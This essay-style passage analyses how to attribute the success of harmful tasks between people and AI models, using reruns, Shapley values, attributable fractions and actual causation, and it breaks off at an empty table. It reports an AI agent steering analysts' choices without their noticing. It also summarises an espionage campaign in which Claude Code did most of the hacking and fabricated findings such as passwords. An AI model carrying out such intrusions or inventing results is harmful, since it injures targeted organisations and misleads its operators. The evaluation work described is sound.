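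Participants are also unreliable judges of influence. After Kim and colleagues showed ten people an analysis of their own conversations, the participants' ratings of who had contributed what moved by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which Anthropic asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst made five decisions, each between two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each decision, a coin flip secretly determined which option the AI agent would favour.

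The analysts went along with the agent on almost all the decisions. When explaining their choices, more than three quarters repeated its arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the AI. In a later survey, about half the respondents rated the final recommendation as more their own than the AI's. An evaluator who relied on interviews would have missed much of the agent's influence.

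Language models can also read failed sessions and name the mistake that caused the failure. Evaluators can check such a verdict by correcting the named step and rerunning the session from there. If success becomes much more common, the verdict was probably right. If the success rate doesn't change, the model may have named a harmless error, or a later mistake may have been enough to cause the failure anyway. Evaluators therefore have to measure the accuracy of automated verdicts on a sample of reruns or on sessions in which they planted the error themselves. Agreement between two models that read the same log is weak evidence, since both may give the same plausible but wrong explanation.

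### How long the work would have taken without the model

Developers also ask experts to estimate directly what would have happened without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes such estimates from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic announced in November 2026. Participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with the earlier Opus 5.5.

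Sixteen hours is two working days, so the estimate implies that the model made the work about 7.5 times as fast, if the graders had the same number of people in mind. If the participants with Opus 5.5 also had 16 hours, the speedup for them would be 4.2 times. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other thought it would have been impossible to finish in the time without the model.

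These figures are useful as a sign of direction but are a poor measure of danger. No submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the graders were estimating how long it would take to reproduce plans that mostly would not have worked. Graders may also give a higher number to a longer report, and models can make reports longer very easily. A person working without the model would leave out whatever they didn't need instead of trying to reproduce the report, and might reach an equally good plan much sooner.

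Graders may also underestimate how long a person would have spent finding the route that worked, because a finished report leaves out the dead ends. People also misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work. Anthropic could calibrate the estimates by asking a few similar teams to do the task without the model and timing them. If graders guess 15 days for work that takes 6, evaluators can correct later estimates, at least on similar tasks.

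The rise from 8.4 to 15 days is easier to interpret than either number alone if the same graders used the same standard for both models. If they consistently guessed twice too high, both figures would double and their ratio would stay the same. Mowshowitz sees the results as a modest improvement and agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but wants to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Without that number, the 15-day figure can't count for or against the decision that the model falls short.

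### Other sources, early suggestions and backups

Every method that starts from a log risks giving the model credit for help that people would have found elsewhere. The Active Site trial shows how large this error can be. People with models made fewer internet searches than people without them, presumably because they asked the models instead. In the DNA assembly task, 12 people with models succeeded, but so did 14 of the 76 people without them. An evaluator who read only the 12 successful logs might find an essential piece of advice in every one and conclude that all 12 people had needed the model.

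Reruns can allow for this by giving people the tools they would have had without the model. In the session described earlier, deleting the ninth answer lowered the success rate from 90% to 60%. If people with a search engine find the same error and the rate recovers to 85%, the model's answer added only 5 percentage points to the chance of success. It may still have saved time, so evaluators should record how long the search took. The delay may be too long for an attacker with a deadline or a limited supply of materials.

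An early suggestion creates a different problem. If the model proposes an approach in its second answer, the person's later messages will be about that approach, so deleting only that answer leaves the model's idea in the session under the person's name. Evaluators have to rerun the session from that point, which means early answers take the most work to test. The new sessions soon have little in common with the recorded one, and their results vary more.

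Randomising the model's suggestion before a session starts removes the need to reconstruct the session afterwards. In the Anthropic experiment that Turner describes, coin flips decided which option each analyst's agent favoured, so the two groups of analysts could be compared. An analyst who ignored the agent would still have matched its preference about half the time, so the rate of agreement overstates the agent's influence. If analysts agree with the agent in a fraction m of decisions and each option is equally likely to be favoured, the agent's effect on the choice is 2m − 1. Agreement of 90% would therefore mean an effect of 80 percentage points.

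Changing someone's choices doesn't necessarily change whether they succeed. Both options in the experiment were defensible, so an analyst who switched from one to the other might have produced an equally good report. Similarly, in a dangerous task, a model may determine which of two workable approaches an attacker takes without making the attacker more likely to succeed.

Deleting answers one at a time also fails when either of two answers would be enough on its own. Suppose that in another session the model gives the same warning in its third and ninth answers. Either warning would save the plan, so deleting only one doesn't change the result.

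| Version of the session | Success rate | Loss compared with the full session |
|---|---|---|
| Both warnings kept | 0.90 | – |
| Third answer deleted | 0.90 | 0 |
| Ninth answer deleted | 0.90 | 0 |
| Both deleted | 0.60 | 0.30 |

When two answers back each other up, an evaluator who tested each one separately would conclude that neither mattered. Backups can also appear during the reruns. After evaluators delete the model's warning about an error, the model may notice the error again in its next reply, and the session may still succeed. The deletion then shows that this answer was unnecessary, but not that the model was. To measure the model's contribution, evaluators would have to remove the warning wherever it came up, or finish the session without the model.

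Testing every combination of answers quickly becomes impractical. A session with 12 answers has 4,096 possible sets of answers to keep or delete, and testing them all at 29 runs each would take almost 119,000 runs. Evaluators can reduce the number of runs by grouping answers that serve the same purpose, such as all the warnings about one error, and deleting each group together. In the example, this would reveal the loss of 0.30 but not how much of it to attribute to the third answer and how much to the ninth, since either would have been enough without the other.

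## Dividing the result between person and model with the Shapley value

Evaluators need a rule to divide the loss of 0.30 between the two answers that gave the same warning, or the running example's success rate of 0.60 between the person and the model. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which gives each partner the average amount it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining.

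### From four success rates to two shares

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. A cooperative game has a set of players and a value function, which assigns a number to every possible group of players, including the empty group. The number is what that group would achieve without the other players. A model, a search engine or a laboratory can be a player, because players don't have to be people or have goals. In the running example, the value function v consists of the four success rates: v(nobody) = 0, v(person) = 0.10, v(model) = 0.30 and v(both) = 0.60.

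Two players can join in two orders.

| Order | Person adds | Model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person first, then model | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Model first, then person | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The model therefore gets 0.40, or two thirds of the result, and the person gets 0.20, or one third. As a formula,

model's value = ½ × [v(model) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(person)].

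The person's value uses the same formula with the person and the model swapped. When the rate with neither partner is zero, each partner gets its solo rate plus half the interaction. Here the interaction is 0.20, so the model gets 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 and the person gets 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

With n partners, the value of partner i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of partners in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i, and the second is what i adds by joining them. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it down to 1, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, the number of orders in which three partners can join. With three partners, i joins first in a third of the orders, second in a third, and last in a third.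 Each of the other two partners joins first in half of the orders where i is second.

### Why this rule and not another

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that only one rule meets a short list of conditions. The modern list has four.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to what all the partners achieve together |
| Symmetry | Two partners that add the same amount to every group get equal shares |
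| Null player | A partner that adds nothing to any group gets nothing |
| Additivity | If evaluators add the results of two tasks, each partner's share of the total is the sum of its shares in the two |

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, Shapley's own list has three conditions, because his version of efficiency also requires that a partner that adds nothing receives nothing.

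The running example shows how the conditions leave only one answer. Its success rates are the sum of three simpler games. The first is worth 0.10 whenever the person takes part, the second is worth 0.30 whenever the model takes part, and the third is worth 0.20 only when both do. The model adds nothing to the first game, so the person gets all 0.10. Likewise, the person adds nothing to the second, so the model gets all 0.30. The two are interchangeable in the third game, so each gets 0.10. By additivity, each one's total is the sum of its shares in the three games, which is 0.20 for the person and 0.40 for the model.

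Additivity is the least obvious of the conditions. It rules out dividing the result in proportion to the solo rates, which seems just as fair but gives different totals depending on whether evaluators divide each task separately or add the tasks first. Under proportional division, the model would get three quarters of 0.60, or 0.45, and the person would get 0.15. Suppose that in a second task the person succeeds 30% of the time alone, the model 10%, and the pair 40%. Dividing each task separately gives the person 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 successes over the two tasks. But if evaluators add the tasks first, each partner has a solo total of 0.40, so the person gets half of the pair's total of 1.00, or 0.50. The Shapley value gives the person 0.50 either way.

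*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that the conditions single out the same rule even if they hold only for the game in question, the smaller games that some of its players could form, and sums and differences of these. This matters because some people may still doubt that a rule for one task should depend on what happens in others. Game theorists have also derived the rule without additivity, by requiring a partner's share to depend only on what that partner adds to each group.

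None of these proofs gives a deeper reason than symmetry for splitting the interaction equally, and symmetry depends only on the success rates. In the third game, a person who wants to carry out an attack is interchangeable with a model that answers thousands of people at once, because neither gains the extra 0.20 without the other.

### Shares in the virology protocol trial

Anthropic's virology protocol trial with Mythos Preview included the three conditions the calculation needs: biologists with only the internet, the model alone, and biologists with the model. If each critical failure avoided counts as a gate passed, the model alone passed an average of 14.0 of the 18 gates, and biologists with the model passed 13.7. With neither biologists nor the model, there is no protocol to pass any gates, so the value is zero.

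Anthropic shows the average for the internet group only in a chart. An unofficial summary of the system card, *Claude Mythos Preview*, puts it at 11.6 failures, or 6.4 gates passed. That figure is approximate, since the summary also has 6.5 failures for Opus 4.6 where the card has 6.6. If h is the number of gates that people pass without the model, then

person's value = ½ × h + ½ × (13.7 − 14.0) = ½h − 0.15.

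With h at 6.4, the person gets 3.05 gates, or 22% of the 13.7, and the model gets 10.65, or 78%. Each extra gate that people could pass alone would add almost 4 percentage points to the person's share.

People get 22% of the result even though the model did slightly better without them. Their share comes entirely from the order in which they join first and pass 6.4 gates. In the other order, they join a model that already passes 14.0 and lower the total by 0.3. The 22% therefore reflects what people could do alone, which on average added nothing to what the model could do.

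The groups were also very small. If individual results typically differed from the group average by two gates in the internet group and by one in the others, the 95% interval for the person's share would be roughly 15% to 29%. That interval doesn't account for the extra tools the model had in its solo runs.

Graders also scored the protocols on a 96-point scale, which gives a different division. *Section 2*, another unofficial summary, reports that average scores ranged from 27% of the available points in the internet group to 68% for the model alone. Biologists with the model therefore scored at most 68%, so their share of the joint result was at most about 20%. If they scored 60%, their share would be 16%. If only a protocol without critical failures counts, every condition scores zero and there is no result to divide.

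A share can be negative. In an earlier variation on the running example, the model succeeded in 75% of attempts alone but only 60% with a person. The person's value would be ½ × 0.10 + ½ × (−0.15) = −0.025, and the model's would be 0.625, which is more than the pair's success rate. The arithmetic is correct, but saying that the model was responsible for 104% of the result would confuse most readers.

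Anthropic did not need to divide the result between person and model for its own assessment. It would have considered the trial notable if biologists using the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, a standard that depends only on the joint result.

### Equal shares from opposite situations

The calculation reduces several success rates to one number per partner, and very different situations can produce the same numbers. Suppose an attack always succeeds when the required partners are present.

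| Situation | Person alone | Model alone | Both | Shapley value of each | Loss if the model is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Blocking the model stops every attack in the first situation but none in the second, because there the person would succeed without it. A developer who knew only that the model's share was one half couldn't tell whether safeguards would prevent any attacks.

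The partner who joins second adds the whole result when both are needed, and the partner who joins first adds it when either is enough. Each partner is first in one order and second in the other, so averaging over the two orders gives each of them half in both cases. Either of the two warnings in the recorded session was enough, so each gets 0.15 of the 0.30, although deleting just one of them changes nothing.

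Both situations can also occur within one set of attempts. In the earlier example, either partner could do task A alone, while task B needed both. The shares are again one half each, but removing the model prevents only task B.

### Who counts as a partner and what counts as success

So far the person working alone has had a search engine, as the comparison group in a trial would. Evaluators could instead count the search engine as a separate partner. Suppose that without it the success rates are 0 for the person, 0.10 for the model and 0.30 for the pair. With it, they are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, as before, and the search engine alone has a success rate of 0. The model's value falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the person's falls from 0.20 to 0.15, and the search engine gets 0.15. The model's share drops from 67% to 50%, even though nobody has done anything differently.

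A second model has a stronger effect if it is interchangeable with the first, so that having both is no better than having one. A laboratory changes the shares differently, because it may be necessary for success. For the last row of the table, suppose the running example takes place in an automated laboratory that the person and the model can each operate, and that nobody can succeed without it.

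| Partners counted | Person's share | Model's share | Share of the added partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and model | 33% | 67% | – |
| Search engine added | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Interchangeable second model added | 39% | 31% | 31% |
| Necessary laboratory added | 19% | 36% | 44% |

With ten interchangeable models, each would get about 5% and the person would get about 47%. Each developer could then report that its product had a very small share, even though removing all ten models would lower the success rate from 0.60 to 0.10. The laboratory takes the largest share because every success depends on it. Every success also depends on the electricity supply, so it would get a large share too if the calculation included it.

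The people can also be counted as one partner or several. In a trial of Mythos 5, Anthropic asked five teams to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an operations expert and someone skilled in using language models. If evaluators counted the team as one partner, and both the team and the model were essential, the model would get half the credit for any success. If they counted the three people separately and all four partners were essential, the model would get a quarter. Evaluators therefore need to fix the list of partners before they see the results, and they should base it on a decision that someone could make. A developer that controls one model has a reason to count it separately, whereas a regulator that could restrict all such models has a reason to count them as one.

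How graders score the outcome matters just as much. Suppose a person alone always produces a plan worth 4 points out of 10, the model alone one worth 6, and the two together one worth 8.

| What counts as the result | Person alone | Model alone | Both | Person's share | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 4 | 6 | 8 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Passing, with a pass mark of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
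| Passing, with a pass mark of 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Passing, with a pass mark of 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The model's share ranges from half to all of the credit, even though the plans are identical in every row. For a dangerous task, the pass mark should be the point at which a plan would work, but graders can rarely locate that point exactly.

### The cost of testing every group

Calculating the Shapley value for n partners requires a value for each of 2ⁿ groups. Two partners make four groups, and ten make 1,024. Half of the groups include the person, so half the conditions need human participants.

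Hong and colleagues needed 153 people over about two months to compare only two conditions. With four partners, such as a person, a model, a search engine and a second model, eight conditions would involve the person. Keeping the groups the same size would take about 610 people and, if the cost rose in proportion, about $7.6 million instead of $1.9 million. Evaluators could spread the original 153 people over the eight conditions, since each partner's share is an average over many groups, but about 19 people per condition would be too few to learn much about any one condition. Anthropic's three-person teams and the model also make four partners, and so 16 possible groups, but the trial had only five teams.

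Evaluators can reduce the number of runs by drawing some orders at random, adding the partners one at a time in each order, and averaging what each partner adds. For the recorded session with 12 answers, sampling about 730 orders with one run at each step would take about 9,500 runs instead of almost 119,000, and would estimate each answer's value to within about 0.05. This is accurate enough to pick out two warnings worth 0.15 each, but too rough to rank answers worth 0.01 or 0.02.

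Sampling saves much less when each run needs a new person. Participants can't forget a task they have already attempted, and sampling doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed to average out luck. With only three or four partners, evaluators would usually do better to test every group.

For teams made up only of AI agents, researchers can simulate the missing groups. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose doing this to train such teams. In their example, one agent plans an analysis, one queries a database and one interprets the results. To find out what the team would achieve without the database agent, they replay the recorded session until that agent's first turn. From then on, the other two agents write new messages, while a fixed stand-in replaces the database agent and either does nothing or answers as an older model would.

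If the older model standing in for an agent is nearly as good as the agent, the agent's share will be close to zero. A team made up entirely of stand-ins may also solve some tasks. The shares then add up only to the real team's gain over the stand-ins, although Yang and colleagues write that they add up to the team's whole score. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the method.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) does report experiments, in which a planning agent gives subtasks to worker agents. It calls the full calculation intractable and approximates a worker's credit by how much the team's score falls when that worker's contribution is masked. Training that included these credits averaged 32.6 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the best rival method. The approximation may be good enough for training, but it is an ablation loss, so the credits, unlike Shapley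 values, need not add up to the joint result. If either partner could produce the result alone, masking one would not lower the score, so both would receive zero credit.

AI researchers also use the Shapley value to explain individual predictions and to estimate the value of pieces of training data. The main human trials of dangerous capabilities have not divided their results into Shapley shares. Active Site, Amazon, and Scale AI with SecureBio compared groups through success rates, scores, differences or ratios, and Anthropic's biological trials rely on scores, expert ratings and comparisons between groups.

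### Other ways to handle the interaction

The simplest alternative is to leave the interaction undivided. In the running example, evaluators would report 0.10 for the person, 0.30 for the model and 0.20 for the part that requires both. This distinguishes two situations in which the Shapley values are the same. If both partners are needed, the solo results are 0 and the interaction is 1, but if either is enough, each solo result is 1 and the interaction is −1 because the successes overlap. With two partners, the four original success rates can be recovered from these figures and the rate for nobody. With four partners there are 11 possible interactions, so evaluators may have to report only the largest.

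The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf popularised as a measure of voting power, averages over groups instead of orders. It gives equal weight to every group a partner could join:

βᵢ = Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)] ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹.

This index measures how much a partner adds on average if each of the others is equally likely to be present or absent. For two partners it equals the Shapley value, but for more, the shares generally don't add up to the joint result. In the laboratory example, it gives 0.25 to the laboratory, 0.20 to the model and 0.10 to the person, which makes 0.55 instead of 0.60. With an interchangeable second model, the total is 0.65. The index is therefore better suited to comparing the influence of different partners than to dividing a fixed total. It also gives each of two partners one half, whether both are needed or either is enough.

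Other variants drop symmetry and count only the orders that make sense, or give some orders more weight. If the order in which the person comes first has weight w, the model's value in the running example is 0.30 + 0.20w, so its share of the total can be anywhere from 50% to 83%. One could argue that the person always comes first, because the model does nothing until somebody types a request. The model then gets 0.50, which is its uplift, and the person gets 0.10. One could also argue that the model comes first, because it was on sale before the person decided to attack anything, and then each gets 0.30. Restricting the orders makes sense when one partner's work can't start without the other's, but in a conversation the two take turns, so neither order describes what happened.

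Triantafyllou and colleagues developed a method for the narrower question of how one agent's action came to affect the outcome. It first estimates how different the outcome would have been if the agent had acted otherwise. It then splits that difference into the part that came through other agents' later choices and the part that came through changes in the situation, and uses the Shapley value to divide the first part among those agents.

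Suppose an AI agent edits a plan and explains the edit to a person, and this raises the chance of success from 60% to 90%. Evaluators might find that the edit alone would have raised it to 70%, even if the person had acted as before. The other 20 percentage points would have come from what the person did differently after reading the explanation. A safeguard that removed only the explanation would leave the first 10-point increase in place. The researchers tested their method in simulations, including one of sepsis treatment, where they could specify how each agent and the patient would respond to a change. Evaluators have no such model of a real attacker, so they would have to estimate the responses from reruns with new participants.

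### Shares of the result and shares of the blame

Some researchers have used the Shapley value to divide blame as well as results. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that such rules place more blame on whoever contributes more to the task, and that they use the real probabilities of each outcome and ignore what each party ought to have known. For example, if a model wrote most of a protocol for someone who had convincingly described a vaccine project, its share of the result would be large even if nothing in the conversation had suggested a weapon.

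Their alternative starts by comparing two policies, such as letting an AI system make decisions with occasional human help and leaving every decision to people. If the first policy is a and the second is a′, the blameworthiness of choosing a is

δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(bad outcome under a) − P(bad outcome under a′)}.

They then reduce this number if policy a saves money or effort. In the running example, giving people the model instead of only ordinary tools would have a blameworthiness of 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, the same as the uplift. The reduction is reasonable for a hospital that accepts a few more errors in return for much faster diagnosis. For a dangerous task, the saving should raise the number instead, because a model that saves attackers money or effort does more harm.

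For individual errors, Qi and colleagues ask whether a person deciding alone would have made the same mistake, and whether the AI system had flagged the case for human review. They tested this method on chest X-rays, with a weak image-recognition network that could refer doubtful cases to a stronger one. The stronger network stood in for a doctor, so no human made any decisions in the test.

| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
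|---|---|---|
| The "doctor" would also have been wrong, and the AI system flagged the case | 2 | The doctor |
| The "doctor" would also have been wrong, but the AI system did not flag the case | 83 | The AI system and whoever designed the flagging |
| The "doctor" would have been right | 73 | The AI system and whoever designed the flagging |

The AI system and its designers are therefore responsible for 156 of the 158 errors. In 83 of these cases, flagging the case would not have prevented the error. Qi and colleagues still hold the system and its designers responsible, because under their standard a responsible AI system should ask for help when help might prevent an error.

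This fits how people often judge carelessness, but it requires an agreed standard for what the system should have done, which the success rates can't provide. The categories also assume that everyone wanted the right diagnosis. In a deliberate attack, the person wants the harmful outcome, and the closest equivalent to flagging a case would be for the model to refuse or alert its developer. By the same reasoning, a developer could be responsible for a model that failed to refuse an obviously harmful request, even if the attacker would have succeeded without the model and its counterfactual contribution was therefore zero.

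## Attributing a single incident

Suppose someone has broken into a company's network with a model's help, and investigators have to decide whether the person could have done it without the model. They can't rerun the break-in, so they turn to trials on other people. In the running example, 60 of every 100 people succeed with the model and 10 of every 100 succeed without it. Some of the 60 may have been able to succeed without the model, but the averages don't show which ones, or whether this intruder is like them.

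### How likely it is that the model was needed

The attributable fraction is the share of successes with the model that would not have been expected without it. If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it,

attributable fraction = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ = 1 − 1 ÷ uplift ratio.

In the running example this is (0.60 − 0.10) ÷ 0.60, or about 83%. The figure describes a group. For every 60 successes with the model, there would have been 50 fewer without it.

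The probability of necessity is about one success. It is the chance that a success which did occur with the model would not have occurred without it. No trial can measure it directly, because each person attempts the task either with the model or without it. But Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, showed that data from a randomised trial confine it to a range:

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) ÷ p₁,

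where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers, and the lower limit is zero if the model made people worse. In the running example, the range is 83% to 100%.

The limits depend on how the model affects the 10 people in every 100 who would succeed without it. If all 10 also succeed with it, only 50 of the 60 people who succeed with the model needed it, or 83%. If it misleads all 10 into failing, all 60 needed it, or 100%.

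The upper limit falls below 100% only when the success rates with and without the model add up to more than 100%. If 80% succeed with the model and 50% without it, between 30 and 50 of every 80 successes with the model needed it, or 37.5% to 62.5%.

If a model never turns a success into a failure, the probability of necessity equals the attributable fraction. This assumption, which epidemiologists often make about harmful exposures, is doubtful for AI models. In the Active Site trial, models gave novices wrong advice about assembling DNA, which could have caused some of them to fail when they would otherwise have succeeded. Investigators should therefore treat the attributable fraction as a lower limit on the probability of necessity.

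According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required an exposure to double the risk before they hold anyone responsible for a particular illness. A risk ratio of 2 gives an attributable fraction of 50%, so with a higher ratio, the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the illness. A lower ratio doesn't show that the exposure was probably unnecessary. Active Site's combined estimate was that models multiplied novices' success rate by 1.42, which means the probability that a successful novice needed the model has a lower limit of 30%. If fewer than half of people succeed at a task with or without the model, the upper limit is still 100%. A small average uplift is therefore weak evidence that a particular person didn't need the model.

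### When the attacker differs from the people in the trial

These limits apply to someone who resembles the people in the trial. But a trial assigns the model at random, whereas attackers choose whether to use one, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a painkiller to show how far the attributable fraction can be from the probability of necessity. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who took the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who didn't. The attributable fraction is therefore 12.5%, which on its own would favor the manufacturer. Outside the trial, patients chose for themselves, and 2 of 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of 1,000 non-users. At the trial's death rate for patients who didn't take the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken it. The deaths among non-users already account for all 28,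 so neither of the two users who died would have died without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

The correction can also go the other way. Suppose 100 of 200 would-be attackers use a model and 60 of them succeed, while only 2 of the 100 who don't use it succeed. If a trial on similar people finds a 10% success rate without the model, about 20 of the 200 would have succeeded had nobody used it. Two of those are non-users, so the other 18 must be users. At least 42 of the 60 successful users therefore needed the model, and the lower limit falls from 83% to 70% because the people who chose to use the model were already more capable. Investigators can rarely do this calculation for real attacks, because they would have to count the attackers who failed.

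Information about the attacker can help more. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower limits from measurements of people's characteristics. For example, suppose half the people in the running example are skilled and succeed 20% of the time alone, while the others never succeed alone. Both groups succeed 60% of the time with the model, so the overall rates are still 10% alone and 60% with the model. The lower limit is then 67% for a skilled attacker, and the probability is exactly 100% for an unskilled one.

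### Why the fractions add up to more than 100%

The same calculation works for the person. The model alone succeeds in 30% of attempts, so the person's attributable fraction is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or 50%. This and the model's 83% add up to 133%.

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman explained totals above 100% in 1976 with the idea of a sufficient cause. Rothman and Greenland define it as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the outcome. Each condition in the set is a component cause, and the set would not have produced the outcome without it. *The causal pie model* borrows Rothman's example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. Removing any of the five puts the light out, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%.

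The successes in the running example can have several sufficient causes. The table gives two of the ways 60 successes could have come about, assuming neither partner ever spoils what the other could have done alone.

| What would have been enough | No overlap between solo abilities | Some overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person | 10 | 0 |
| Only the model | 30 | 20 |
| Either one | 0 | 10 |
| Neither one, so both were needed | 20 | 30 |
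| **Successes that needed the model** | **50 of 60** | **50 of 60** |
| **Successes that needed the person** | **30 of 60** | **30 of 60** |

With no overlap, the calculation counts the 20 successes that needed both partners twice, once for the model and once for the person, which accounts for the extra 33%. With some overlap, it counts 30 successes twice and leaves out the 10 in which either partner alone would have been enough. The success rates fit either column, but the difference matters to an investigator because neither partner was necessary in those 10 cases, even though at least one of them must have caused the success.

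### When either cause would have been enough

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. The test works when both the person and the model were needed, but fails when something else would have produced the same result. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, give the example of two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns it down just before fire B arrives. The house would have burned without fire A, so under the test fire A did not cause its destruction, although most people would say it did.

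Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation repairs the test by letting investigators hold some other facts fixed while they imagine the cause away. They proposed several versions. In the simplest, from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, an event is a cause if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. If the event had been different, and some set of other facts had stayed exactly as they were, the outcome would not have happened.
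3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Investigators imagine that Suzy didn't throw, while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle then stays intact, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because the bottle still breaks without it, whatever they hold fixed.

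The same reasoning applies to an attacker whose software sends each request to model A and turns to model B only if A refuses. If A writes a working program, A fails the but-for test because B would have written one had A refused. But B in fact wrote nothing, and with that held fixed, removing A leaves the attacker without a program, so A was an actual cause and B was not.

A finding of actual causation establishes that the model helped produce the result, but not that blocking the model would have prevented the result. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses a similar distinction drawn by the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins. Excess cases would not have occurred without an exposure, while etiologic cases include any in which the exposure played a part. The attributable fraction counts only excess cases. In the running example, the model may have helped produce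 all 60 successes even if 10 of those people would have succeeded without it.

The answer also depends on which events investigators include in their description. If they record only that Suzy and Billy threw and that the bottle broke, nothing in the description distinguishes the two throws. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence as an advantage because it makes people argue about which description is accurate. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of actual causation is the right one, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) compares twelve. An investigator should therefore state the facts behind a verdict, such as whether model B was ready to answer, since readers may accept the facts but prefer another definition.

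Actual causation is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn it into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. An event that wasn't a cause gets zero. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

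The degree of responsibility distinguishes two situations that the Shapley value treats alike. The person and the model each have a degree of 1 if the attack needed both of them, and 1/2 if both acted but either would have been enough. These degrees aren't shares of the result, since they add up to 2 when both parties are needed. They also don't measure blame, which Chockler and Halpern calculate separately based on what each party knew.

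### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort.

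People chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude. They also approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it and deciding which data to take. According to Anthropic's shorter account, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

The human share depends on what investigators count. Humans accounted for between about 1% and 14% of the time in that sequence, but 100% of the critical decisions, because the attack would have stopped if the operators had withheld approval. Neither percentage measures what the group could have done without Claude.

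Suppose three of the 30 attacks succeeded and the group's own hackers would have had the same success rate per target. The model's contribution then depends on how many targets the hackers could have attacked by hand.

| Targets the group could have attacked without AI | Expected break-ins without AI | Attributable fraction | Share of tactical work done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 80–90% |
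| 10 | 1 | 67% | 80–90% |
| 30 | 3 | 0% | 80–90% |

The share of work is the same in every row, but the attributable fraction ranges from zero to 100%. A model can also be necessary while doing very little of the work, for instance by correcting one fatal error.

The evidence doesn't settle which row is closest to the truth. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and the group relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools. It could probably have attacked at least some of these targets without Claude. But Claude sometimes made several requests per second and worked on many targets at once, which a human team would have struggled to match. Claude probably contributed most clearly to the number and speed of the attacks. Rothman and Greenland's definition of a cause includes anything without which the event would have happened later, so speeding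 up an attack can count as causing it.

The 80–90% figure is uncertain even as a measure of work. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of activity, and could see only the group's use of Claude. Any planning or hacking that people did elsewhere would lower the AI's share. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Some of the steps counted in the AI's share therefore contributed nothing or created more work for the operators.

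### Five biology cases from 2026

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes cases in which the users were working scientists. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. Their research could have led to treatments or to more dangerous viruses and toxins. No attack took place, so an investigator would first have to decide whether the result to attribute is a written proposal, an experiment or a dangerous product.

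| Case | What the model did | What complicates attribution |
|---|---|---|
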